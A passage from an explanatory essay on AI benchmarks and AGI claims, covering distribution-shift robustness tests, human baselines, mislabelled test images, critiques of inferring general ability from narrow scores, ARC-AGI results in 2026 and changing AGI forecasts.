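The scores in *The Many Faces of Robustness* are enough for a rough version. ResNet-50 and the larger ResNet-152 differ by 1.1 points on ordinary photographs and by 5.2 points on ImageNet-R. A straight line through these two networks therefore predicts about 4.7 points on ImageNet-R for every point on ordinary photographs. The table applies it to two other networks:

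| Network | Ordinary photographs | ImageNet-R | Predicted | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.1% | 36.1% | 36.1% | 0 |
| ResNet-152 | 93.2% | 41.3% | 41.3% | 0 |
| ResNet-50, ten times more labelled pictures | 93.0% | 37.2% | 40.4% | −3.2 |
| ResNet-50, trained on distorted copies | 92.0% | 46.8% | 35.6% | +11.2 |

Two networks are far too few to fit a reliable line, but the contrast in the last two rows is large. More labelled photographs helped on ordinary pictures but did less than expected on drawings. The network in the last row trained on copies of the photographs that programs had distorted in many ways, which presumably made texture and colour less useful as clues. It did no better on ordinary pictures but much better on drawings.

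The same approach did not work for every shift. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained networks to recognise types of business from pictures of storefronts in North America. Errors roughly doubled on storefronts in France, and none of the distortion methods they tried helped much. No method they tested improved robustness on every test. Effective robustness therefore depends on the shift as well as the network, and a network can have plenty of it on drawings and none on French storefronts. The measure also doesn't include a human score, so even a large positive value doesn't show how far a network is from human performance.

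### CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, learned from pictures and their captions on the web instead of from a fixed list of categories. One of its two networks turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other does the same with text. Training adjusts both networks until a picture's numbers are closer to those of its own caption than to those of other captions. To classify a photograph, a user writes a phrase for each candidate category, such as "a photo of a tricycle", and CLIP picks the phrase whose numbers are closest to the picture's. Researchers could therefore test CLIP on a benchmark such as ImageNet without training it on that benchmark's labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification.

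Before CLIP, networks' scores on the shifted tests rose linearly with their ImageNet scores, and even very large training sets raised shifted-test scores only slightly above this trend. *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings et al., 2023) describes CLIP and a similar model, LiT, as a break from the trend, with much higher accuracy on shifted pictures than their ImageNet scores would predict.

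CLIP's results on the shifted tests were stronger evidence of general ability than Microsoft's 4.94% error rate on ImageNet in 2015. Microsoft's networks had trained on photographs from the same collection as the test, so they could benefit from learning the annotators' habits and the usual backgrounds. CLIP had not been fitted to ImageNet's labels, so it had much less opportunity to learn those habits, and backgrounds that help on ImageNet are little help in recognising a chair upside down in a bathroom. Shifted tests also come closer to what people mean by general ability, which includes being able to use a skill in circumstances one didn't practise for. Still, all these tests measure object naming, and a model could get a perfect score on every one without being able to plan a journey or follow an argument.

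CLIP also made it harder to define a distribution shift. ImageNet-R tests models on renditions such as drawings, which ImageNet excludes, but CLIP was trained on images from the web, where drawings are common. Hendrycks and colleagues had already met this problem with a network pretrained on about a billion Instagram pictures. The network did better on ImageNet-R, but they did not count this as evidence that pretraining gives robustness, because Instagram has renditions too.

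CLIP's gain still has value, because adults have also seen thousands of drawings and get credit for recognising them. The older comparison was unfair to networks in that respect, since a ResNet trained only on photographs lacks this experience. Experience may not be the whole explanation of human skill, since some other primates also recognise shapes in line drawings. However, ResNet-50's 36.1% measures how well a network extends what it learned from photographs to drawings, while CLIP's score measures how well a model recognises drawings when its training probably included many.

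More seriously, the training data may contain the test pictures themselves. The pictures in ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch all come from public websites, so a web-scale collection could include the same files, perhaps with captions that give the answers. ObjectNet is the safest of the tests in this respect because its photographs were new. Barbu and colleagues prohibited training on them and put a one-pixel red border around each to make copies easier to find in other datasets.

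### How people do on such pictures

The makers of these tests mostly took human robustness for granted. Hendrycks and Dietterich pointed out that people have no trouble with a new Instagram filter, and the ImageNet-R group cited older research in which people recognised scenes from line drawings as quickly and accurately as from photographs. Neither observation provides a human score on ImageNet-C or ImageNet-R, so no model's score on them can be called super-human on that evidence. The human figure for ImageNet-A, about 90%, is the makers' estimate for their own graduate students, who had memorised the categories to build the test.

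Robert Geirhos and his colleagues compared people with networks directly, using their own sets of distorted pictures. In 2018 they found that people were clearly more robust. Networks could learn to handle a distortion by training on it, but they didn't then handle other distortions better, whereas people coped well with new ones. In 2021 they tested models with newer designs and much larger training sets. People and models chose among 16 categories, and people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026) cites this work as a sign that more advanced models were narrowing the gap on distorted pictures.

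The short viewing time makes the comparison between human and machine mechanisms fairer. A standard image network passes a picture through its layers once, and human vision probably works in much the same way for the first 200 milliseconds. With more time, later stages send signals back to earlier ones, so a brief glimpse does not measure how well people can see.

Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether people and networks get the same pictures wrong. Two observers who are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of pictures even if their mistakes are unrelated (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so only agreement above that level suggests that they make similar mistakes. In a 2020 experiment that Peychev and colleagues cite, networks agreed strongly with one another in their errors, but people and networks agreed barely more than by chance. People and networks can therefore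 score equally while recognising things in quite different ways.

ObjectNet has had the most thorough human tests, although none covers all of it. Mayo and colleagues took 2,500 photographs from ObjectNet and 2,500 from ImageNet, in 50 shared categories, and cropped each to its object. Over 2,600 crowdworkers saw pictures for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds and then chose among the 50 category names. In a laboratory version with 12 people and 200 pictures, accuracy at 10 seconds was nearly 100%. Online it was about ten percentage points lower, probably because people at home were more distracted.

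ObjectNet and ImageNet pictures were about equally hard for people, judging by how long they needed to see them, but networks did much worse on ObjectNet. This is good evidence that the networks' losses came from what they had learned rather than from bad photographs, although cropping had removed the clutter. The researchers also found that both sets consist mostly of pictures that people recognise at a glance. Models did far worse on the few that people needed longer to recognise, and CLIP models held up best.

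A group at the University of Plymouth showed how much the comparison between people and models depends on the task. In *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, 25 people sorted 600 ObjectNet photographs into ten categories. They got 92% right when they saw an image for 200 milliseconds and 86% right when they saw it for 50. CoCa, an image–text model from 2022, matched them at the longer viewing time and was slightly ahead at the shorter one. Some of the older networks did well on drills and safety pins but poorly on plates, vases and baskets.

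Then the group removed the list of ten names. People could type any word they liked, while the models had to pick from all 1,000 ImageNet categories. With unlimited viewing time, people named 94% of the objects in full photographs, and CoCa named 70%. When people saw each photograph for only 50 milliseconds, they named 71%, about the same as CoCa. So on similar photographs, CoCa either matched people or trailed them by 24 points, depending on the answers available and how long people could look.

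The 24-point difference is somewhat too large. For the naming task, the researchers kept only photographs that eight volunteers had all named correctly, which favours people in the same way that ImageNet-A's selection disfavours ResNets. Choosing among 1,000 names, some nearly synonymous, is also a different task from typing a word. But the large effect of viewing time on people is hard to dismiss, since both groups saw the same photographs.

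*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) found the same effect with objects turned to odd angles. People still recognized the objects reliably, but leading vision networks and chat models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, did not, except for Google's Gemini 1.5, which did very well. When people had only a brief look, their accuracy fell to the level of the networks, though they still made different mistakes. People seem to need time for extra processing of an unusual view, and most models in 2024 had no equivalent process. Gemini's result suggests that this limitation was temporary.

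### Scores in 2026

Volkov and colleagues, who relabelled ImageNet, looked for wrong labels in these sets by running two current models on them, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2 (an image–text model that works much like CLIP). They report how often the two models gave the same answer and how often that answer contradicted the official label. On ImageNet-A, for example, the models agreed on 3,541 of 7,500 pictures and contradicted the label on 14.8% of those, so both matched the label on the other 3,017, or 40% of the set. Each model must have scored at least 40%, and probably a good deal more, since this count leaves out pictures that only one of them got right.

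| Test | Early score | Both 2026 models right | Human figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 2% (ResNet-50) | 40% | About 90%, an estimate |
| ImageNet-R | 36% (ResNet-50) | 72% | None from its makers |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 12% (AlexNet) | 56% | None from its makers |
| ObjectNet, shared categories | About 30% | 58% | Nearly 100% in the laboratory, on cropped pictures with 50 choices |

Even these minimum scores are far above the early ones. They don't show whether either model beats people, because they are minimums and no human score in the table comes from the same pictures under the same conditions.

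Among ImageNet pictures with a single label, ReImageNet's annotators marked 410 in which the object is a toy, a drawing or some other imitation. GPT-5.4 was 2.3 points less accurate on these than on all single-label pictures, and the classifier EVA-02 was 4.2 points less accurate. In 2020, ResNet-50 had lost 56 points on ImageNet-R, which includes renditions such as tattoos and origami. A loss of 2 to 4 points is no longer a serious weakness, although the 410 pictures are probably less extreme than those renditions, because ImageNet's original annotators were supposed to reject drawings.

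### Wrong labels in the robustness tests

When two good models agree with each other and disagree with the label, the label may be wrong. On ImageNet-A this happened in 14.8% of the cases where the two models agreed, but that figure is not the share of wrong labels, because two models can also make the same mistake. On ImageNet's photographs, with the corrected labels, the models' shared answers were wrong 2.57% of the time. Volkov and colleagues subtracted this and estimated that at least

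$$(0.1480-0.0257)\times 3541\approx 433$$

pictures have a wrong label, or 5.8% of ImageNet-A. The same calculation gives at least 5.6% for ImageNet-Sketch, 2.3% for ObjectNet and 1.5% for ImageNet-R. They call these lower bounds, but that holds only if the models share mistakes no more often on the new pictures than on ImageNet's. For pictures selected to fool networks this is doubtful.

In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) had one annotator check the labels on 200 ImageNet-A pictures without seeing any model's answers. Of the 140 pictures that could be decided, 10% had wrong labels, about the same as ImageNet's own rate of 11.1%. The sample is small, with a 95% interval from 5% to 16%, and the 60 undecided pictures could change the figure substantially.

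A much higher rate would not have been surprising, because collecting pictures that networks get wrong also collects pictures with wrong labels. Guo ran 66 classifiers on ImageNet's validation photographs and looked at the 1,892 that every one of them missed. According to ReImageNet, 61% of these have a wrong label. His figures imply that about a fifth of the wrongly labelled photographs were missed by all 66 classifiers, compared with fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Graduate students spent months choosing ImageNet-A's pictures by hand, which probably kept many wrongly labelled ones out.

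ImageNet-Hard also contains many faulty labels. Its makers took pictures from seven image-classification datasets, including ImageNet itself, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, and kept those that a CLIP model got wrong in all of 324 different crops. They removed 2,280 pictures with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were faulty. Guo puts the share at 36%, or 44% after allowing for errors that his annotator missed. The annotator rejected 66% of the labels in the ObjectNet portion, but some of those are probably correct, because the photographer knew what the object was even if nobody else can tell from the picture.

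Corrected labels can reverse a conclusion about robustness. For 22 CLIP-style image–text models, effective robustness on ImageNet-Hard was −3.7 points with the official labels and +2.1 with corrected ones. Some of the corrections relied on AI judges, and an image–text model had suggested some of the options they chose from, which may have favored similar models. On the half of the test where people had supplied the new labels, effective robustness rose from −12.5 to −8.4 points but stayed negative. The test's images were selected because a CLIP model had misclassified them, so a negative figure for similar models is hardly surprising.

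Wrong labels in ImageNet-A limit what a comparison with people could show. If 10% of the labels are wrong, someone who named every object correctly would score about 90%, the same as the estimate for the graduate students. A model that scored 95% would look super-human, but it would have to match the wrong label on at least half of the mislabelled pictures.

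## The argument from narrow scores to near-term AGI, and its critics

Better labels and larger panels can settle whether a machine beats people at naming photographs. What that would mean for AGI is a separate matter. Getting there takes several more inferences, and the people who made them between 2015 and 2018 rarely wrote them all down. Pieced together, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A machine beats people at a task, such as answering questions about a paragraph.
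2. People need a broad ability for that task, such as reading comprehension.
3. So the machine has some of that ability.
4. The same method works on many tasks.
5. Machines pass each new test faster than the one before.
6. So they will soon pass people on the remaining tasks too.

Steps 1 to 3 are an argument from ability, which treats a high score as a sign that the machine shares something with the people it beat. The other three steps are an argument from method and pace, which doesn't need a human baseline, since a fall in error from 26% to 3% is equally steep whether the human error rate is 5% or 1%. Hassabis, Brockman and Sutskever relied mainly on method and pace, while most critics have attacked the argument from ability.

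### From a score to an ability

Machines have beaten people at some of these tasks. Microsoft's 2015 lead over people on ImageNet was too small to be meaningful, but in 2022 the network Greedy Soups outscored the best of five trained people on a test that allowed one guess per photograph. Critics dispute whether a machine that outscores people has the ability a person would need to get the same score.

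Chollet argues that a person needs general ability to learn chess, but a machine doesn't. The same is true of other tasks, because an engineer can write a skill into a machine as rules or train the machine on enough data to acquire it. Chollet concludes that success at a single task doesn't demonstrate intelligence, unless the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range of tasks.

Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose that one candidate in ten can read with understanding, and that such a candidate passes a certain reading test 95% of the time. If the candidates are people, hardly anyone else passes, say 1%. The probability that a person who passed can really read is then

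$$\frac{0.1\times 0.95}{0.1\times 0.95+0.9\times 0.01}\approx 0.91$$

Now suppose the candidates are networks trained on 100,000 similar questions, and a network without general reading ability still passes 60% of the time by using shortcuts. By the same calculation, passing the test raises the probability that a network has real reading ability from 10% to 15%, compared with a rise from 10% to 91% for a person.

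In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) calls inferring general intelligence from right answers a logical fallacy, affirming the consequent. General intelligence would produce right answers, but a system without it could produce them too. He is right that a score can't prove how a machine got its answers. It can still be evidence, and that evidence gets stronger as testers rule out other ways of passing. The HANS sentences ruled out one of these, relying on word overlap, and BERT failed them.

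Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. Two programs may play a new game equally well, one after 50 rounds and the other after 50 million. An ordinary leaderboard would rank them equally, but by Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent.

Critics who argue this way are often accused of moving the goalposts. The writer Pamela McCorduck observed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something clever, critics replied that it wasn't thinking. Chollet answers that the intelligence involved in computer chess belonged to the researchers who worked out how to write the program. That seems fair for Deep Blue. It also gives critics some obligation to say in advance what a machine would have to do to count as intelligent, which Chollet did by publishing his own test.

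Dileep George of Vicarious, the company whose Breakout experiments Marcus had cited, argued in *What Can the Brain Teach Us About Building Artificial Intelligence?* (2017) that "human-level performance" is meaningless as a yardstick for progress towards AGI. His team had found that DeepMind's Breakout player did far worse after a change in screen brightness alone, a change that wouldn't bother a person. He too set conditions for comparing systems with people, and wanted researchers to reserve such comparisons for tests in which a system learns from few examples, copes with data unlike its training data, and handles new questions or tasks.

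The ImageNet networks of 2015 met none of George's conditions. Later systems met more of them. GPT-3 could do SuperGLUE's tasks from a few examples, and CLIP could recognize objects in drawings and odd poses. So deep learning could achieve at least part of what George thought was missing in 2017.

### What the tests are named after

The name of the General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE) naturally leads readers to suppose that a machine that outscores people on it understands language in general. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, calls such names "wishful mnemonics", a term borrowed from Drew McDermott. In 1976, McDermott complained that programmers would label a piece of code UNDERSTAND and then believe it. He suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood something. If GLUE had had a similarly neutral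 name, hardly anyone would have read the score of 87.6 that Microsoft announced in June 2019 as a milestone towards understanding language.

The issue is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that ImageNet and GLUE lack it as measures of general vision and general language understanding. Their title comes from a children's book in which Sesame Street's Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. The museum has a room for carrots, a room for things you might find on a wall, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

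Raji and colleagues mainly object to how benchmark makers chose the tasks. A test of general ability should sample that ability systematically or follow some theory of what it consists of. Instead, they find "samples of convenience", tasks that happened to have data available. SuperGLUE's history supports this objection, since its makers dropped candidate tasks on which BERT did too well. That was a sensible way to build a lasting test, but the average score doesn't estimate how well a machine handles language as a whole, because the eight tasks weren't a systematic sample of it.

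Raji and colleagues also cite an older complaint by the researcher Kiri Wagstaff. People had competed for decades to build the best classifier for small public datasets of irises and mushrooms, and she could find no sign that their work had affected botany or mycology.

They go further and argue that no dataset could measure general ability, because every dataset is finite and specific. This seems too strong. A driving test covers only a few streets but still helps predict how the candidate will drive on others. Researchers can check whether a benchmark score carries over in this way, and they have done so for ImageNet, using the new photographs of ImageNetV2. So an ImageNet score does measure an ability to name objects in photographs outside the dataset, but that is a small part of seeing.

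Raji and colleagues discuss only general ability within vision or language, not AGI. But if GLUE can't support a claim about language in general, it can hardly support one about most of what people do with their minds. They mention that Sutskever cited ImageNet in a 2018 talk as evidence of progress towards general AI. Their objection weakens that talk less than it weakens Microsoft's press releases, because Sutskever used the falling error rate to show how well deep learning was working. The error rate could be evidence of that even if it measured only performance on ImageNet.

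By the time of Schlangen's *On General Language Understanding* (2023), the best system on SuperGLUE was well above the human score. Schlangen writes that either machines had achieved general language understanding or the test had missed much of what such understanding consists of, and he reports that most of the field had settled on the second explanation.

His explanation is that these tests use written text between strangers, who share no situation and can't ask each other when something is unclear. Children start with face-to-face talk, and many learn formal writing only through school. A person who can answer SuperGLUE's questions has therefore almost certainly learned to hold a conversation first, whereas a machine can learn to handle written text without learning to converse. This extends Chollet's point about chess by explaining why the missing abilities would be hard to notice from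 the score.

### What people supply, and what models have since done

Roitblat also argues that people do most of the work behind a language model. He lists seventeen human contributions, from the training data to the wording of the prompt, and one contribution by the machine, the adjustment of its parameters. He compares the model to a runner who drives most of a marathon and walks the last few feet.

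One of Roitblat's examples is the Bongard problems, a set of visual puzzles. Each shows six drawings on the left and six on the right, and the solver must say what the left-hand drawings share that the others lack. The answer might be anything that a person can see in a picture. In 2018 Kharagorgiev got a neural network to do fairly well at a modified version, in which it only had to choose which of two drawings belonged with a group. He had trained it beforehand on a million images made from 24 basic kinds of shape. Roitblat thinks most of the intelligence in that result was Kharagorgiev's. One could say much the same about Microsoft's result on the pronoun puzzles in GLUE, for which the company built a special component.

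Roitblat wrote in 2025 that models could repeat known insights from the web but couldn't solve an insight problem for which nobody knew the answer. One known insight problem is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two opposite corners are removed. Trying every arrangement would take a person far too long. But opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so the dominoes can't cover the board.

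That was wrong within about a year. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks of points and lines. Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions an AI-built proof that the equations of fluid flow can blow up under an outside force. Mathematicians had worked on both problems for a long time, and no website had the answers.

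Roitblat's remaining argument is that people had already posed the problems, in a form where a proof either works or doesn't. He considers finding the right formulation harder than solving it. High-school algebra is enough to use Einstein's equation for mass and energy, but coming up with it required a new idea of what mass is. Many problems people care about, such as what to do about climate change, have no agreed formulation, and solved conjectures don't show how well machines would do at those.

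In his warning about underclaiming, Bowman criticised researchers for citing the failures of old systems as evidence against new ones, and he also objected to arguments about what machines can never do in principle. His example is Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's argument that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, because meaning connects words to things outside language. Bowman accepts this under some definitions of "meaning", but he points out that nothing follows from it about how well the system will do on tasks that consist entirely of language. A translation program could build a detailed internal model of the world from text, use it for every sentence, and still count as working without meaning.

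The same reply limits what Chollet and Roitblat can show about AGI. A machine that matched people across most cognitive tasks by clumsy or borrowed means would still count as AGI. Its methods matter to the forecast only if they make it fail on tasks that nobody prepared it for. There was good evidence of such failures between 2017 and 2019, when game-playing systems did badly at Breakout after the bat was moved and BERT misjudged certain pairs of sentences. Anyone making the same case against the systems of 2026 needs evidence that those systems fail in this way too.

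Bowman also worried that companies that saw a model doing useful work would not listen to researchers who said it understood nothing, and might then ignore those researchers' correct warnings that the model was doing harm.

### One method, many tasks

Mitchell's best-known objection is to treating narrow success as a step towards general ability. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, in which people assume that all work on computer intelligence lies on one continuous line with AI at the end, so any improvement counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell found the assumption in descriptions of Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and GPT-3, the last of which had been called a "step toward general intelligence".

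The monkey cannot reach the moon by climbing taller trees, and at some point it needs a rocket. It is therefore useful to know whether a method keeps working on new problems when it is scaled up or modestly changed. GPT-3's method did, whereas Deep Blue's did not extend far beyond games like chess. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how GPT-3 had basic skills in translation, arithmetic and answering questions, its successors added programming and the interpretation of images, and OpenAI's o1 then beat people with PhDs on a test of graduate-level science. With hindsight, the description of GPT-3 that Mitchell criticised looks reasonable.

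Later progress has confirmed this step of the argument more clearly than any other, and has confirmed more than anyone claimed at the time. In 2015 "one method" meant that engineers could train a separate network for each task by similar means. BERT still needed a separate copy for each part of GLUE. By 2026 a single model could do all those tasks and many others with no further training. Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, think this breadth is what has changed. They note that machines have been super-human at narrow tasks for decades. Google's search engine has recalled more facts than any person for years, and nobody has called it AGI.

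Mitchell's history of the field still gives some reason for caution. In the 1980s, expert systems were also one method that worked on many tasks. Engineers interviewed specialists and wrote down their knowledge as rules for a program to apply. Governments and companies invested heavily, but the systems could not handle unfamiliar cases, because the specialists had relied on common sense that no one had thought to write down. Funding collapsed by the end of the decade. When Mitchell finished her PhD in 1990, people advised her to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. In 2021 she expected the cycle of investment and collapse to continue, but so far it has not.

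In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) conclude that people may develop AGI "within the coming years or decades", with hardly any use of narrow scores. They mention human-level play at StarCraft 2 and at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, but rely more on the speed of progress and on networks becoming more general: learning from fewer examples, carrying skills from one task to another, and reasoning in several steps.

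They also give a reason to think machines could go well beyond people. A human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and engineers regularly make neural networks three times larger. The comparison is suggestive at best, since brains differ in more than size, and tripling a network has never by itself produced a change like the one between chimpanzees and people. It also gives little indication of when machines might surpass people.

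Shah and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, use super-human results for a narrower purpose than the press did. They want to show that human ability is not a ceiling at which AI will stop improving. Their examples are chess, the quiz show Jeopardy!, Go, the Japanese game shogi, and predicting the shapes of proteins. In chess the best program has a rating of 3643, and the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Under the standard formula the program should take this share of the points:

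$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-(3643-2882)/400}}\approx 0.988$$

Programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs, so the figure is rough, but nobody doubts who would win.

One clear superhuman score in a narrow field is enough to refute the belief that machines can't exceed people because they learn from people or because people build them, even if the machine can do nothing else. But it doesn't show how far machines still are below human level in other fields. Shah and colleagues separate the question of whether machines can exceed people from the question of when. They say they are highly uncertain about timing and claim only that very capable AI by 2030 is plausible, which is enough for their purpose of planning safety measures.

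### Whether the rest will fall soon

Machines have not always passed each new test faster than the last. They took five years to match Andrej Karpathy's score on the ImageNet challenge, about a year and a half to pass the human score on SQuAD, and little more than a year on GLUE, but about 20 months on SuperGLUE. These times depend partly on how fast machines improve and partly on how hard each test is for the machines of its day, and SuperGLUE was deliberately made harder. A shorter time therefore doesn't show whether machines improved faster or the test was easier.

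Computing power gives a steadier measure of pace. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly trends: each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation as the year before, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about three. Together these come to

$$1.5\times 2.5\times 3\approx 11$$

which they round down to a tenfold increase each year in what they call effective compute. ImageNet supplies some of the evidence. Between 2012 and 2019, according to work that Shah and colleagues cite, the computation needed to train a network to AlexNet's accuracy fell by a factor of 44.

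However, the date of AGI depends on how effective compute converts into abilities, which nobody knows. Suppose machines can do 400 of 1,000 kinds of mental work, and effective compute grows tenfold each year. If each tenfold increase adds another 20 kinds, machines will take 30 years to do them all. If each increase halves the number that remain, fewer than 20 will be left after five years. Both possibilities fit the same trend in computing power, and they might be hard to tell apart during the first year or two because researchers mainly test the kinds of work for which they have a benchmark.

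The tasks that remain may also be harder for machines than the ones they have already learned. Mitchell cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who noticed that computers easily reach adult level at checkers and intelligence tests but struggle with the skills of a one-year-old. People judge a task's difficulty by the effort it takes them, so they overlook how complicated seeing and walking are. A forecaster who expects machines to master such skills soon, because they have already mastered tasks that people find hard, may therefore be mistaken.

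Fletcher and Vu Khan similarly distinguish between closed and open worlds. A benchmark consists of well-specified problems with answers that can be marked, whereas in much of life goals conflict, information is incomplete, and part of the work is deciding what the problem is. They conclude that benchmark results are "probably necessary but insufficient evidence" for AGI. A machine that failed SuperGLUE would not be AGI, so each passed benchmark removes one reason to think AGI is far off, even if it gives little reason to think AGI is near.

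Genewein and colleagues write that over the past decade AGI has gone from "far-fetched speculation" to a target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations. Their reasons for thinking it might be close are computing power, investment and the growing range of what models can do. Although they build these systems and expect a great deal from them, they leave open whether AGI is near, because the current approach could reach its natural limits by the end of this decade.

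### Chollet's own test

Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, in 2019 as a test designed so that training on more data would not be enough to score well. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 squares on a side. In every pair the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules draw only on knowledge Chollet considers nearly innate in people, such as the idea of an object, small numbers and simple geometry. Every puzzle has a different rule, so practice on old puzzles should help less than it does on other benchmarks.

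Roitblat doubts that even this test can reveal reasoning. He imagines developers generating every grid pattern that fits the constraints and paying people to label the transformations, so that a model would only have to look up the answer. Generating every pattern is impossible, since a 30-by-30 grid in ten colours has $10^{900}$ of them. But developers could train a model on a very large number of artificial puzzles, which would blur the difference between reasoning and practice that Chollet wanted to measure.

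AI systems can now solve most of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the second version of ARC. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24.03% on the hidden puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams scored above 85%, the threshold for the grand prize, in the results of 4 December 2026. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) names Yi-Chia Chen as the prize's first winner. All the winning systems run without an internet connection, and anyone can inspect their code.

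*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard. It uses an open Chinese language model with 176 billion parameters, which Frieder compressed to run on four modest graphics chips. Several copies of the model work separately on a puzzle. Each writes a small program meant to carry out the hidden rule and tests it on the example grids. Another copy then inspects the solutions and revises them. Frieder credits the score to many design and training choices, none of them decisive on its own. This is compatible with Roitblat's view that much of the intelligence was the designer's, although the designer had never seen the hidden puzzles and the model wrote the programs that solve them.

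The *Leaderboard* of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs these tests, describes the first two versions as measures of passive intelligence. The third, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small video games without instructions. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a set of permitted moves, and must work out by trial and error what the objects are, what the moves do and what counts as winning. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the score compares the number of moves a machine needs on each level with the number people needed when they first met the game. A score of 100% means that the machine finished every level at least as efficiently as those people. Of all the tests discussed so far, this one comes closest to Chollet's definition of intelligence.

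The scores depend enormously on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game:

| When (2026) | Model | Games | Harness | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best at launch | Semi-private | Official | 0.51% | Zeng and colleagues |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Official | 7.78% | Zeng and colleagues |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Official | 13.33% | Zeng and colleagues |
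| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Schema, by Zeng and colleagues | 95.35% | Zeng and colleagues |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% | ARC Prize |

Three of these rows use the same network, GPT-5.6 Sol. Schema has a model write its theory of each game as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan its moves. The 95.35% score somewhat overstates the model's performance, because Zeng and colleagues replayed any game that scored below 80 with the model set to reason for longer, and kept the better result. The public games are also open for anyone to study. But these two factors fall far short of explaining the rise from 13% to 95%.

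OpenAI had found something similar with less effort. Its researchers were puzzled that a model that had solved an open problem in mathematics did so badly at simple puzzle games. They changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning from one move to the next and condensed its history when that grew too long, and the score tripled. Before the change, the model had in effect been losing most of what it had worked out as it played.

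This episode supports both sides. A person who could settle a famous conjecture in graph theory would surely learn a children's puzzle game without special arrangements, so the low score illustrates Chollet's point that a machine can have a skill without the other abilities that accompany it in people. Yet taking 7.78% as a measure of what the model could do would have badly understated its abilities, which is the mistake Bowman warned about. The model's score depended on the test conditions, much as the human baselines for ImageNet and GLUE had.

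GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in September, at a cost of $26,000, using ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* called this the best result to date. An October 2026 EconoTimes article reports a second score of 99.9% for the model with a special setup called a Provider Adapter, and Faisal reports 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with such an adapter. Tufa Labs won the December competition, where systems had to run offline on limited hardware, with a score of 72.56%. Frieder's entry scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard without training on the test games. It learned each game by trying short sequences of moves and keeping files of the rules it had confirmed or ruled out.

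By the end of 2026 machines could do most of what Chollet had asked for in 2019, and with a suitable harness nearly all of it. It is no longer reasonable to say that they have only narrow skills learned from data. They can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game in about as many moves as a person, at least when the game is small and fits on a grid. In 2025 Shah and colleagues still expected machines to lag well behind people at learning new things on the fly, and they named ARC as a test of that skill. Partly because they expected this lag, their safety plan did not cover the risk that a model's goals might drift as it learns.

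Success on ARC doesn't establish AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it, because that definition concerns economically valuable work. EconoTimes noted that OpenAI had published no result for GPT-6 Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks.

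## How expected dates for AGI moved, 2020–2026

Super-human benchmark scores seem to have had little effect on when AI researchers expected AGI. Machines passed the human scores on SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE between 2018 and 2021, but researchers' combined forecast for human-level machines moved only one year earlier between surveys in 2016 and 2022. It then moved thirteen years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. The biggest AI news in that period was ChatGPT, which scored below people on several SuperGLUE tasks.

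### Three surveys of AI researchers

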